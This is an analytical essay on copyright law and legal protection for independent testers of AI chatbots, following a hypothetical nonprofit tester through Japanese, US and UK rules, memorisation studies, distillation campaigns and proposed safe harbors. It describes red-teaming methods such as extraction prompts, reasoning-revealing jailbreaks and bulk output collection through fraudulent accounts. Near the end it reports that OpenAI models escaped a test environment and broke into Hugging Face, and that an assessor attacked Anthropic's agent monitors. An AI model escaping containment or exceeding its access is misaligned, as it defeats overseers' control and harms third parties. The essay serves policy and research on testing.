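Japan's Agency for Cultural Affairs, which is responsible for copyright policy, published guidance in 2024. A committee of experts adopted the main document in March, and the agency summarised it in English as *General Understanding on AI and Copyright in Japan*. The committee interprets Article 30-4 as not applying when enjoyment is one of several purposes for using a work. Its examples concern developers, such as a company that deliberately overtrains a model on a small set of works so that the model will reproduce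 their expression, or one that stores articles so that a chatbot can repeat passages from them to its users.

A red teamer also tries to make a model reproduce protected expression, so a publisher could try to use the first example against her. The comparison is weak if she only counts the matches, because the developer in that example wants customers to read the output. It becomes much stronger if she sells access to the outputs or publishes them as a collection.

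The guidance also advises developers to strictly avoid collecting works from websites they know to be pirate sites, though it does not treat every such copy as automatically outside the exception. It suggests that the proviso may apply when someone bypasses a technical barrier to take material from a site whose owner appears to be preparing a database for sale. A robots.txt file therefore matters somewhat for Ruth, even though Japan has no formal opt-out.

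None of this binds a court, and Japanese judges have had few opportunities to interpret Article 30-4. In August 2025 three large newspaper companies, Yomiuri, Nikkei and Asahi, sued the AI search company Perplexity in Tokyo for using their articles to answer questions. Those cases concern answers that people read in place of the news, so Ruth could learn little from even a clear win for the newspapers about copies that only her software processes.

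### The American precedents closest to testing

Section 107 of the US Copyright Act requires courts to consider four factors in deciding whether a use is fair: its purpose and character, the nature of the copyrighted work, how much of the work the defendant used, and the effect on the work's market or value. Judges weigh these factors together. Much depends on whether the use is transformative, meaning roughly that it serves a new purpose instead of replacing the original.

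The case most like Ruth's is *A.V. v. iParadigms* (2009). Four high school students sued the company behind Turnitin, which stores pupils' essays and compares later essays with them to catch plagiarism. The company copied every essay in full, kept it and made money from the service. The Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, still found fair use, because the company used the essays to detect copying, a purpose unrelated to what the students wanted to express, and because the stored essays did not replace the originals in any market. Ruth's software does much the same job, but it checks a chatbot instead of a pupil. The case also helps the auditing company, since iParadigms was a commercial business.

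In *Authors Guild v. HathiTrust* (2014), the Second Circuit, the appeals court in New York, considered a collection of more than ten million scanned books held by a group of university libraries. Anyone could search the scans, but the results showed only page numbers and the number of hits. The court found this use highly transformative. It also refused to count the licence fees authors might have charged for searches, because lost fees matter only when the new use substitutes for the original work.

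A year later the same court decided *Authors Guild v. Google*. Google had scanned more than 20 million books for commercial purposes, and its search results displayed short snippets of text. The court approved the snippets largely because Google had made it hard to read a book through them. Even with great effort, a user could assemble only scattered fragments totaling at most 16% of a book. The case supports testers both in keeping complete texts on a secure computer and in publishing brief extracts from them.

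Copying for research is not always fair use. In *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco* (1994), the Second Circuit ruled against an oil company whose scientist had photocopied journal articles for his files. He wanted the articles at hand to read, which is the use journals sell, and publishers already had a system for selling permission to photocopy. Ruth's case is safer because a program, not a scientist, uses her copies. If she also used the corpus as the office's free newspaper archive, her case would be much closer to *Texaco*.

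### Ruth's test set under the four factors

The purpose of the copying favours her, because she uses the 1,000 news articles and book passages to measure a chatbot, while their publishers sell them to be read. Her nonprofit status helps a little. Under the Supreme Court's 2023 decision in *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith*, a judge would ask whether the copy and the original have the same purpose, and whether the use is commercial. A commercial auditor would therefore have to rely more on the difference between measuring and reading.

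The nature of the works makes copying news reports, which are largely factual, easier to justify than copying novels, which are highly creative. Courts seldom decide a case on this factor.

Ruth copies whole articles, but courts accept complete copies when a new purpose requires them. Whether hers does depends on the test she is running. She needs a particular article to find out whether a chatbot repeats it. But if she is testing whether the chatbot can summarise news in general, a publisher would ask why she didn't use articles that were in the public domain, under an open licence, or written by herself.

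On market harm, the newspaper would struggle to show that Ruth's locked folder of articles leads anyone to cancel a subscription. Its better argument is that it could have sold her a licence for testing. HathiTrust is a good answer to that in the Second Circuit, especially while nobody sells such licences. But if publishers begin to offer evaluation licences at reasonable prices and testers buy them, a court may find it easier to treat unpaid testing as a lost sale, as the court did with photocopying in Texaco.

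### What the AI training cases add

Newer rulings in lawsuits against AI developers concern training. Ruth does not train models, so the results do not apply directly to her, but the courts' reasoning about purpose, market harm and the source of the copies is more useful.

Ross Intelligence, a start-up, built a search engine that answered legal questions with passages from court opinions. Contractors wrote about 25,000 memos to train it, taking many of the questions from headnotes, the short summaries that editors write for Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal database. Thomson Reuters sued in 2020. On September 29, 2026, the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court in Philadelphia, ruled that Ross's copying was not fair use. Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026) described it as the first such ruling by a US appeals court.

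The court saw little new in Ross's use of Westlaw's headnotes. Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". The headnotes help lawyers find relevant law, and Ross used them to build a product with the same purpose. Using them to train an AI did not change that purpose. Ross advertised directly against Westlaw, and some law firms switched.

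The court was stricter about need. *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts Ross's argument that it had taken only 0.08% of Westlaw's 28 million headnotes. The court replied that each headnote was a complete work and that Ross could have written its questions from some ten million judicial opinions that nobody owns. "Unlike necessity, ease is not a justification for copying," it held. This is the most serious part of the ruling for testers. It is a problem for a tester who fills a reading comprehension test with newspaper articles because they were easiest to download, but it makes little difference to a test of whether a chatbot recites a given novel, because no other text will do.

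Ross also tried to enter Westlaw with an investor's login after learning that this broke the terms, and one employee used a student account while hiding that he worked for a competitor. The judges said this conduct counted against Ross to whatever extent good faith still matters in fair use. Ruth should therefore get her articles through a subscription in her own name.

Lawyers disagree about how widely the reasoning will apply. Madigan (2026) wrote *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* for the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) calls the decision a disservice to fair use. Before the hearing, Jahner (2026), in *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue*, set out how the facts differ from those of the big generative AI cases.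 Ross's system generated no text, the headnotes were not very creative, and the two products competed directly. Ruth is even less like Ross than a chatbot developer is, because she doesn't compete with newspapers or novelists. The tester most like Ross would be a company that copied a rival's benchmark questions to build a competing benchmark. That company would also have trouble relying on Japan's exception, because of the proviso.

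Five months earlier, in April 2026, the same appeals court had taken a more generous view of fair use in *ASTM v. UpCodes*. UpCodes had republished technical standards that legislators had incorporated into building codes. The court thought UpCodes would probably succeed with its fair use defence, and three of the four factors favoured it, according to the Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *American Society for Testing & Materials v. UPCODES Inc*. UpCodes had copied the standards word for word and partly for profit, but its purpose was to tell people what the law is. The law firm Sterne Kessler attributes the result largely to the standards body's failure to prove that UpCodes had taken its market. Ruth is in a stronger position on both points, since the public never sees her copies.

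Two trial judges in California reached conclusions more favourable to AI developers in June 2025. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup held that training Claude on lawfully bought books was fair use. He found the purpose highly transformative, and the authors had not alleged that Claude gave users copies of their books. He also approved of Anthropic buying printed books, cutting off the bindings and scanning the pages. But Anthropic had also downloaded more than seven million pirated copies for a permanent library, and Alsup ruled that the later training did not excuse this. Anthropic then agreed to pay authors and publishers $1.5 billion. The remaining dispute is over lawyers' fees, and two firms are appealing their exclusion from the award, according to Law360's *Firms Cut From $101M Anthropic Atty Fees Appeal To 9th Circ*.

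Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria decided *Kadrey v. Meta*. He found Meta's use of thirteen authors' books to train its Llama models highly transformative. PayAuthors' *Kadrey v. Meta* (2026) summarises the result as a win for Meta on a record with no evidence of market harm. Chhabria thought other authors might well win by showing that AI-generated books were flooding the market and reducing sales of their books. He was more forgiving than Alsup about Meta's use of shadow libraries, and judged the downloads in light of the training they were for. MediaPost's *Authors Seek To Appeal Pro-Meta Ruling Over AI Training* (2026) reports that the authors, who include Ta-Nehisi Coates and Junot Díaz, asked him in June 2026 to authorise an appeal.

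Chhabria's theory of market harm hardly applies to a tester like Ruth, because her study puts no new novels on sale and so cannot dilute the market for existing ones. Chhabria's decision also relied partly on a test by Meta's expert, who used prompts designed to make Llama recite the authors' books and never got more than 50 words and punctuation marks from any of them. It would be odd if copyright law made such evidence important and then stopped people from collecting it, although Ruth, unlike an expert in a lawsuit, doesn't have the court's protection.

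The US Copyright Office addressed these issues in a report on AI training released in May 2025, shortly before the California rulings. *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* (Kochetkov, 2026) summarises the report's main conclusion: training does not automatically qualify as fair use, and each case needs analysis under all four factors. The Office considered non-commercial research likely to be fair if it does not let people extract the works from a model, and considered it unlikely to be fair to copy expressive works from pirate sites to generate competing content when licences are reasonably available. Most testing is closer to the first case. However, the report does not bind courts, and the Office wrote it with model developers in mind.

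### A hard case: how much of a book has a model memorised?

Memorisation studies are hard for any exception to cover because the researchers have to possess a book and then try to extract a second copy of it from the model. The 2025 study of open-weight models and 200 books from Books3 is an example.

The researchers cut each book into overlapping passages of 100 tokens (words or parts of words), starting a new one every ten characters. The first *Harry Potter* novel has about 77,000 words, or roughly 440,000 characters, which makes about 44,000 passages. For each passage, they gave the model the first 50 tokens and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. They could calculate this from the model's own probabilities without generating any text.

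In one analysis, the researchers counted a passage as memorised if the model had at least a 50% chance of getting 50 tokens in a row right. This standard is demanding because the model must give each correct token a probability of about 98.6% on average (0.986 multiplied by itself 50 times is about 0.5). Meta's Llama 3.1 70B met it for passages covering 42% of the first *Harry Potter* book, compared with 0.13% of *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, the lead plaintiff against Meta. The researchers later got the same model to produce nearly the whole *Harry Potter* book from a few opening words.

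The study involves several legally separate steps, the first of which is holding a complete copy of each book. In Japan, this counts as comparison by computer, which Article 30-4 seems to cover easily. In the United States, the Turnitin and HathiTrust rulings support it. The third fair use factor, the amount copied, is less of a problem than usual because researchers can't use a small sample of a book to measure how much of it a model has memorized.

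Calculating the probabilities adds only temporary copies on the researchers' own computer. Generating the text is riskier because it produces a new copy of the novel. Ahmed and colleagues had to generate text from commercial chatbots because the companies do not reveal the probabilities. Their purpose was still measurement, and they had no reason to let anyone read the result. The legality of this step is not settled in either country, but a court that accepts the reference copy has little reason to object to a second copy that software compares with it.

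Publishing the results is easy to defend if the researchers release only percentages, which are facts. It is harder if they release the recovered text, or a script that lets anyone recover it from a public model. A publisher could then argue that the study lets people read the book for free, which would be market harm under the fourth US fair use factor and a purpose of enjoyment under Japanese law.

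The remaining problem is the pirated source of the books, on which American law is least settled. Chhabria's approach would allow a court to consider the download together with the research it served. Alsup doubted that anyone could justify downloading pirated books that they could have bought, even for a later fair use. Deleting the files afterwards would not solve the problem. Utsunomiya and colleagues argue that a developer's infringement is complete as soon as it makes an unauthorised copy, and the same logic would apply to a tester.

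The money at stake makes the decision fairly simple. Buying 200 books at $15 each would cost $3,000, and Alsup's ruling supports scanning printed ones. If the copyright owners registered their books in time, a US court can award $750 to $30,000 for each work infringed without proof of loss, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. For 200 such books, the total would be between $150,000 and $30 million. A researcher who needs all of Books3 has no similarly cheap alternative and takes a much larger legal risk.

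### Predictability and the cost of a defence

With a listed exception, people can know what they may do before they do it. Article 30-4 is partly a list and partly a principle, so a Japanese lawyer could answer most of Ruth's questions about copying by reading the article and the agency's guidance. The proviso is the uncertain part, because there are so few judgments that nobody can be sure how much harm is unreasonable. An owner who sells some kind of data product can always argue that the copying causes unreasonable harm.

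American law has many more decisions but less certainty. Kochetkov describes its rules as "precise but fragmentary" and available only after litigation. In the Ross case, for example, the trial judge, Stephanos Bibas, largely refused in 2023 to decide fair use without a trial. In 2025 he changed his mind and ruled against Ross, which the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit called an abrupt shift. Even then, the ABA Journal reported, he found infringement for only 2,243 of the 21,787 headnotes in dispute and left the rest for trial. Jenner & Block's *Court Decides that Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training Is Not Fair Use* reports that Bibas counted the amount copied, one of the four fair use factors, in Ross's favour. The appeals court counted it against Ross, though it reached the same result.

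Ross closed its platform in 2021, five years before the appeal ruling, and blamed the cost of the lawsuit. It may well have deserved to lose, but a company with a good defence would also have faced legal bills. This cost is the most serious weakness in the claim that fair use already protects testers. Fair use is a defence that the person who copied has to prove, and a three-person nonprofit may run out of money before a court rules on it.

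The risk for Ruth is smaller than the Ross case suggests. A publisher has little to gain from suing a nonprofit that makes no money from its books, particularly when her results could help authors who are suing the developer. If she wins, the court may order the publisher to pay her legal fees. US law also requires a court to waive the fixed damages if an employee of a nonprofit educational institution, library or archive copied a work with reasonable grounds to believe that the use was fair. That rule could protect a university scientist, but probably not Ruth, because her nonprofit is none of these. Even under a flexible exception, the legal risk still depends partly on who does the copying.

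Japan has no comparable schedule of fixed damages. A tester who misjudges the proviso would normally owe compensation based on the owner's loss or on what a licence would have cost. Deliberate infringement can be a crime in Japan, but for someone who analyses 1,000 articles without sharing them, an honest mistake is likely to cost much less than in the United States.

Neither country's exception settles whether a contract can prohibit the same work, or whether Ruth may break an e-book's encryption to do it.

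## The view that testers should get permission first

Two groups want permission to remain the rule. Copyright owners want testers to ask before copying works into a test set, and developers want them to ask before collecting outputs in bulk or trying to break a model. The two groups often oppose each other in court and have quite different reasons, so a reader can accept one argument and reject the other.

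### Copyright owners and the research exception

The owners' position is clearest in Britain, where section 29A already limits mining to non-commercial research and some people want to widen it. CREATe, a copyright research centre at the University of Glasgow, told a parliamentary inquiry that the section should cover all research and development before a product reaches the market, with developers needing licences only from then on. Google and Microsoft complained that it is hard to say which mining is non-commercial because universities, public bodies and companies now develop AI together.

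The News Media Association, which represents British news publishers, objected that companies could then train models without consent at the moment publishers have the most bargaining power. It also thought publishers would struggle to enforce a rule that depended on the undefined term "market entry".

In its report on the inquiry, *AI, copyright and the creative industries* (2026), the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee sided with the publishers. It was not persuaded that a wider research exception was necessary or desirable, and it asked the government to rule out any reform that would remove the incentive to license works for AI training. It noted that the creative industries contributed £124 billion to the British economy in 2023, compared with about £12 billion from the AI sector in 2024.

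The News Media Association (2026), which represents publishers, welcomed the government's retreat from an opt-out exception in March, then asked it to rule out an exception for "science and research" or "commercial research" as well. In May, Baroness Keeley, chair of the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee, also called for ministers to rule out a commercial research exception (*Committee publishes Government response to AI and copyright report*, 2026). Doing so would leave the legal position of the London company that audits chatbots for banks unchanged.

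### From a nonprofit's dataset to a company's product

The owners' main fear is often called data laundering, a phrase that the technologist Andy Baio popularised in 2022. A nonprofit or university copies works for research, as the law allows, and a company then uses the result in a commercial product without asking or paying the owners.

LAION's image dataset, a list of links to pictures, is the usual example. Stability AI, a London company, helped fund the dataset, then supplied the computing power to train an image generator, Stable Diffusion, on pictures from it. Stability AI sold access to the generator.

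The research exception covers only LAION's own copies. Anyone who follows the links to train a model makes new copies, and a company needs its own legal basis for those, which in the EU would normally be Article 4 with its opt-outs. The company still benefits in practice, because it gets sorted data without having to build the collection, and a photographer looking for someone to sue may find the nonprofit first, as Kneschke did.

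The loophole is more serious if the nonprofit trains the model and gives the company the finished weights, because then the company has never copied a picture. Under the *Getty Images* ruling, the weights are also not an infringing copy in England, though Getty has permission to appeal.

The News Media Association told the Lords committee that section 29A's ban on transferring copies was a deliberate safeguard against research collections becoming an indirect source of commercial training data. The association considers any added risk to partnerships between universities and companies "a feature, not a bug".

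Little of this seems to apply to Ruth. She doesn't use her corpus to train a model, and nobody can launder it while it stays on her computer. Even if a developer obtained it, its 1,000 texts of about 1,000 words each would total roughly a million words. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on more than 15 trillion tokens, around ten million times as much. Ruth also has her own reason to keep the corpus private, because training on a test set raises a model's scores without improving the model, which ruins the test.

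Her prompts are more of a problem. If her account's terms let the developer train on the subscription articles she pastes in, the developer gets them without paying the newspaper. A few hundred articles hardly matter, but a testing firm that sent millions a year would give the developer a substantial supply. Developers could also get articles from large public test sets, which anyone can download and train on.

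The laundering argument is therefore a good reason to bar testers from sharing copies or letting anyone train on them. It's a much weaker reason to require permission before testing, because a tester who follows those two rules gives no company any training data.

### Whether a tester could buy a licence

Publishers also argue that exceptions are unnecessary when licences are for sale. The News Media Association's *AI & Copyright* cites a review that the association and two other publishing bodies commissioned from the consultancy Oliver & Ohlbaum. The review found that a market in licences for AI training data already exists and can grow. The buyers in that market are rich companies that want as much text as possible.

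The Copyright Licensing Agency told a UK Parliament hearing that direct deals tend to be between larger developers and larger publishers. Ruth, by contrast, wants a handful of texts from each of perhaps 200 publishers. If each request took her an hour, she would spend five working weeks on letters before running any tests, and many publishers would probably not reply.

A tester who asks permission might also get the wrong texts. A publisher that has sold its archive to the developer has little reason to help someone look for embarrassing answers, so a corpus of only the works whose owners agreed would be a biased sample. A collective licence for testing, covering many publishers for one modest fee, would solve most of these problems, but publishers may not offer one because testers are a very small market.

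Copyright owners also need to test models. Some red-team them to find out whether developers used their works, and they told the Lords committee that this is slow and doesn't always succeed. GEMA won its case against OpenAI in Munich using prompts that the company had not invited. A publisher may therefore be better off if developers can't require permission for prompts, even if it requires permission for the use of its own articles.

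### Why developers want to know who is testing

A prompt rarely proves who wrote it. When Ruth asks a chatbot for instructions that its developer prohibits it from giving, her prompt may be identical to one a criminal would send. If she applies for permission first, the developer can check her identity and purpose without relying on the prompt.

Developers have published the most evidence about distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Anthropic accepts this as a normal way for laboratories to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models, but objects to competitors doing it covertly and on a large scale. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Google and OpenAI also complained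 of Chinese campaigns that February (Uren, *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, 2026).

In June Anthropic told American lawmakers that operators affiliated with Alibaba had generated 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts in about six weeks, according to Freifeld's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026). By September its count for Alibaba had risen to over 151 million exchanges from May to July, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). Anthropic also attributed 12.1 million exchanges in 14 days to DeepSeek, and about 400,000 requests through more than 1,500 accounts to the phone maker Xiaomi.

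Anthropic has an obvious commercial interest in preventing distillation, which lets rivals copy expensive work cheaply. Its *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) also raises a safety concern, arguing that distilled models come close to the best ones in capability but that companies have released them without comparable safeguards. If that is right, a rule protecting anyone who collects outputs in bulk could make it easier to get help with dangerous tasks.

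Ruth's 50,000 prompts are few next to these campaigns, but an automated system might still flag her account. The accounts in the February case averaged about 670 exchanges each, so her single account would be about 75 times as busy as the average distiller's. She differs from the distillers in using one account, in her own name, and paying with her own card.

Anthropic does not offer Claude in China, but Uren describes a grey market there that resells access through accounts with false identities. Its customers include professors and students, as well as companies that want Claude's outputs as training data. A professor in Shanghai who tests Claude this way for genuine research may share a reseller's accounts with one of those companies.

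Privacy is another reason for developers to control access to their records. Researchers could learn a lot from logs of real conversations, but the users never agreed to share them. Some of the traffic described in Anthropic's September report came from customers of Moonshot, which had secretly forwarded their requests to Claude. It included working login credentials for several Chinese companies and surveillance data about one person's movements. A developer that opened its logs to outsiders would need contracts and supervision to protect the people whose information they contain. This concern doesn't apply to Ruth's script, which collects only answers to her own prompts.

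Developers also worry about testers who publish a flaw before anyone has fixed it. In one campaign that Anthropic describes, a laboratory sent more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique for making Claude reveal its reasoning. The vast majority failed, but the laboratory built a larger campaign on those that worked. If a tester published a list of working techniques, the next attacker wouldn't have to search for them. This is a strong argument for telling the developer early and waiting to publish, as Ahmed and colleagues did with their study of extracted books, but it doesn't show that the developer should be able to forbid the test.

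### How permission works in practice

Developers already give permission in several ways, and in each of them the developer has the final say on who takes part.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the tester | What she can publish | Who can end the access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher access program | The developer, from applicants | Usually her own findings, within the ordinary terms | The developer, as with any account |
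| Contracted pre-release testing | The developer | What the contract allows, often after the developer's review | The developer, within the contract |
| Embedded assessment | The developer, which may also approve individual staff | A report, after the developer has had a chance to request redactions | The developer, within the contract |

A researcher access program is the arrangement most open to someone like Ruth. OpenAI, for example, has offered researchers up to $1,000 in API credit, which would give her up to two cents for each of her 50,000 prompts. The credit may fund her bulk collection, but her red teaming may still break the rules if the usual usage policy applies. Longpre and colleagues concluded in 2024 that such programs could not replace independent access, because they were underfunded, represented too few researchers and were not independent of the companies' interests.

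Contracted testers can examine a model before the public gets it, when their findings can still change the release. But they often have to work quickly. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, note that Apollo Research and Britain's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Testers are also in an awkward position because, as CalMatters' *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) describes, they audit systems on behalf of the companies that make them.

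How much a tester can find out depends on her level of access as well as her time. With black-box access, she can send prompts and read the answers. Grey-box access adds some of the model's internal data, such as the probability it gives to each possible next token. With white-box access, she can examine all the internal calculations and retrain the model to test what it can do. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues combine these with increasing amounts of information about the model to define three levels, AL1 to AL3. They suggest AL1 for a minor update, AL2 for a significant jump in capability, and AL3 for a step change or when the decision to release depends on the result.

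With grey-box access, Ruth could measure memorisation from the chatbot's probabilities, as the researchers did with the 200 books from Books3. But the same probabilities can help a competitor work out the model's size and design, so a developer has some reason to reserve them for people who have signed a contract. The paper recommends precautions common in other industries, such as non-disclosure agreements, temporary accounts that expire automatically, and access only to what each tester needs. Ruth's own account limits how fast she can send prompts and gives her the released product with all its safeguards on, which can hide what the model is capable of.

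Embedded assessors work inside the company and can investigate things that customers never see. Charnock and colleagues describe two early cases in their paper on embedded assessment. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking the systems that monitor the company's own AI agents, and found several unknown vulnerabilities. That summer, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI after the company's models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. The assessors at OpenAI could not query the model involved, and they had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

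Anthropic's chief executive has since promised an ongoing arrangement, and OpenAI's has promised outside assessors access similar to an employee's. The paper suggests making such promises more useful by requiring the developer to give a reason whenever it refuses information and to redact only what is sensitive. The assessors would publish at least every three months and state whether the redactions affected their conclusions, and serious unresolved concerns would go to the company's board. These terms would considerably weaken the developer's control over publication, but it would still choose the assessors.

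The main weakness of relying on permission is that a developer can decline to invite testers who are likely to embarrass it, and readers of the published reports won't know which tests never happened. Still, a developer can give an invited tester far better access than Ruth will ever have, and she could not have found the flaws in Anthropic's monitoring from outside. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than people. Invited testing seems most valuable when uninvited testers can check the same products without asking.

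### The misuse objection to safe harbors

Safe harbors would protect people who test without permission, provided they act in good faith. The obvious objection is that attackers would claim the protection too. Anthropic describes an extortionist who used Claude to break into companies and also claimed to have collected bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two of the victims. Bug bounties are rewards that companies pay outsiders for reporting security flaws.

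Supporters of safe harbors, including Longpre and colleagues, reply that protection would depend on what a tester did, judged afterwards, and not on whether she called herself a researcher. An extortionist would lose protection by demanding money, and a careless tester could lose it by leaking personal data. This answer is convincing for lawsuits, because a developer can wait for the facts before deciding whether to sue.

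Account suspensions are harder, because the developer has to act while it knows very little. Suppose Ruth sends 12,000 prompts at the start of March, each with a different trick for making the chatbot reveal its hidden reasoning, and an automated system flags her account on March 3. Her traffic looks just like that of the laboratory that was preparing a distillation campaign. On April 2 she sends the developer a report listing her methods and the tricks that worked. She has trained nothing and told nobody else, so it is now clear that she was doing research.

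If the safe harbor had banned any suspension until someone had judged the user's conduct, the developer would have had to leave Ruth's account open for thirty days. In that time, a distiller with the same protection for all its accounts would have collected about 26 million exchanges at DeepSeek's July rate of about 860,000 a day. Developers are unlikely to agree to that. If the developer suspends Ruth on March 3 and apologises on April 2, she has lost a month even though the legal protection worked as intended. The developer may also have replaced the model by then, so that she cannot finish the same experiment.

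More accurate detection would help only up to a point. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) reports that Anthropic's classifiers, the programs that flag suspicious requests, produce fewer than 0.1% false positives, though customers may have to pay for legitimate requests that the classifiers block. At that rate, an ordinary customer who sent 50,000 requests would have at most about 50 wrongly blocked. Ruth would probably have far more blocked, because red-teaming prompts resemble attacks by design. As another defence, Claude now shows a summary of its reasoning, which makes its answers less useful for training a rival, but also for a tester like Ruth who wants to know how Claude reached them.

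A developer could slow a suspicious account down instead of closing it. With a limit of 500 prompts a day, Ruth could continue her experiment but collect at most 15,000 answers in a month, which is little use to a distiller. But a distiller with 5,000 accounts could collect 75 million in that time, so the limit works only if the developer knows that each account belongs to a different real person. Ruth would have to identify herself, and perhaps describe her project to the developer or a university before she starts.

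This gives the developers part of what they want, since they would know who is testing. But they could not turn Ruth away for asking unwelcome questions, as they could if she needed their permission. The system would still make some mistakes. When it flags her on March 3, she can reasonably ask for a person to read her explanation within a day or two, but not for a guarantee that the developer will never suspend her.

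## The view that companies should promise not to sue or ban good-faith researchers

In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking AI companies to protect independent testers, according to the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group. They wanted companies to promise not to sue people who test their models in good faith and not to close those people's accounts, but did not ask for a new law or a wider copyright exception. Longpre and colleagues released the letter with a paper by 23 authors that sets out both promises in detail.

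The idea appeals to testers because much of their risk comes from a single company. The developer of Ruth's chatbot wrote the terms she might break, owns the computers it might accuse her of intruding on, and controls her account. It could remove much of that risk by publishing a promise of a few paragraphs on its website.

### The two promises

The proposed legal safe harbor is a promise not to threaten or bring legal action against a good-faith researcher who follows the company's rules for reporting flaws. In wording that Longpre and colleagues drafted based on US law, the company declares that the research is authorised access under the CFAA. It waives any DMCA claim that the researcher circumvented its technical protection, along with any parts of its terms that would forbid the research. If somebody else sues the researcher, the company will make it known that she acted in good faith.

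Some developers had already made similar promises to people who look for security bugs, such as a fault that lets one customer into another's account. The proposal would extend this protection to people testing whether a model will produce anything its usage policy forbids. Ruth could try to make the chatbot write hate speech or recite a novel, as long as generating the text is legal where she lives.

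The proposal adds a technical safe harbor because a company that promised not to sue Ruth could still close her account. The company makes "all reasonable efforts" not to penalise accounts used for good-faith research. It arranges independent and timely review of research proposals, lets suspended researchers appeal, and reinstates those it should not have suspended. It also agrees not to restrict research on the grounds that the results might harm its interests. Ruth needs this commitment because her figures on copied novels could be used in a lawsuit against the company.

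In return for a company's promise not to sue or ban them, researchers take on duties. They must test only the systems the company has listed, report flaws promptly, and avoid disrupting the service or invading anyone's privacy. If they come across another user's data, they must stop, report it and delete their copies. They must also keep the details of a flaw confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. This deadline helps researchers because a developer may never completely fix a jailbreak, and if they had to wait for a fix, they might never be able to publish.

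### Who judges good faith

The most important condition, according to Longpre and colleagues, is that the company must not have sole discretion to decide whether a researcher acted in good faith. In early 2024, Meta and Anthropic both reserved that discretion for themselves.

The condition exists because Ruth needs the promise only when she and the developer disagree. A developer that is grateful for her report won't sue her anyway, but one that is embarrassed by it has a motive to decide that she acted in bad faith, and under a sole-discretion clause that decision ends her protection.

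Under the proposal, protection depends on what the researcher did, and she may have to justify it in court afterwards. A judge can check most of the duties, such as whether she reported the flaw promptly, deleted the private data and waited 90 days. Longpre and colleagues took the approach from an earlier proposal for research on social media, under which protection would depend on the conditions of access and not on who was asking for it. A student or a journalist could then qualify as easily as a professor.

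Anthropic's clause does come with a commitment to "generally presume" good faith if the researcher follows the company's guidelines. A court might also require the company to use its discretion honestly, but a three-person nonprofit would have to pay for a lawsuit to find out whether it would.

### Two ways to keep accounts open

Longpre and colleagues suggest two ways of putting the technical safe harbor into practice.

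In one, the developer lets trusted universities or nonprofits review projects and decide which researchers get access. Each organisation receives its own API keys, codes that identify who is sending requests. If a university approved Ruth's project, her prompts would reach the developer under the university's key, and the university would be responsible for any misuse. Meta has already used the University of Michigan as an intermediary for research on its social media data. Longpre and colleagues proposed starting with the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, a US programme through which AI companies and nonprofits share resources with researchers.

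Letting intermediaries choose the researchers takes that choice at least partly away from the company being studied. But the company still chooses the intermediaries, and Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that it could pick very few or leave out its critics. An intermediary that has to answer for misuse may also become cautious. For example, a university lawyer might well refuse a project involving 12,000 jailbreaks.

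In the other, the developer decides for itself but has to give reasons and allow an appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer. The paper sketches a version with advance registration. Before starting, Ruth submits her name, API key, affiliation, timeline and the prohibited topics she plans to test. If an automated system flags her account, the developer can suspend her if she hasn't registered. If she has, the developer checks whether she belongs to a recognised research institution, whether her prompts match her plan, and whether she has broken the disclosure rules.

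Registration would make it much easier for the developer to distinguish Ruth from a distiller, but the sketch has two problems for her. Its example of a fair timeline for appeals is 30 days, and a wait that long could ruin an experiment. It also checks affiliation, so a tiny, little-known nonprofit could follow every rule and still fail the check. The legal safe harbor was designed to avoid judging researchers by who they are.

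### What companies promised in 2024

Longpre and colleagues compared the policies of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere. According to a later summary by Stanford HAI, they found that none comprehensively protected third-party research.

Anthropic and Meta had legal safe harbors for security research only. Meta's covered attempts to extract training data from Llama 2, which is close to what Ruth wants to do, but Meta kept sole discretion over who qualified. Cohere, Google, Inflection and Midjourney had no safe harbor, though Cohere's usage policy allowed deliberate attacks on its models if testers reported the prohibited outputs immediately and used them only to document the attack.

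Accounts had even less protection. Only OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney let users appeal against enforcement, and only Google and Inflection explained blocks to users in reasonable detail. Testers had reported suspensions at several of these companies.

After reading a draft of the proposal in January 2024, OpenAI widened its safe harbor to include "academic model safety research". Longpre and colleagues judged this policy the closest of the seven to what they wanted, but thought it was still unclear which activities it covered.

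### What companies promise now

Since then, developers have expanded their bug bounties, but most of these programs still exclude ordinary jailbreaks. A company may still permit research on flaws it doesn't reward. That permission matters because a company's promise not to sue usually covers only research within its policy.

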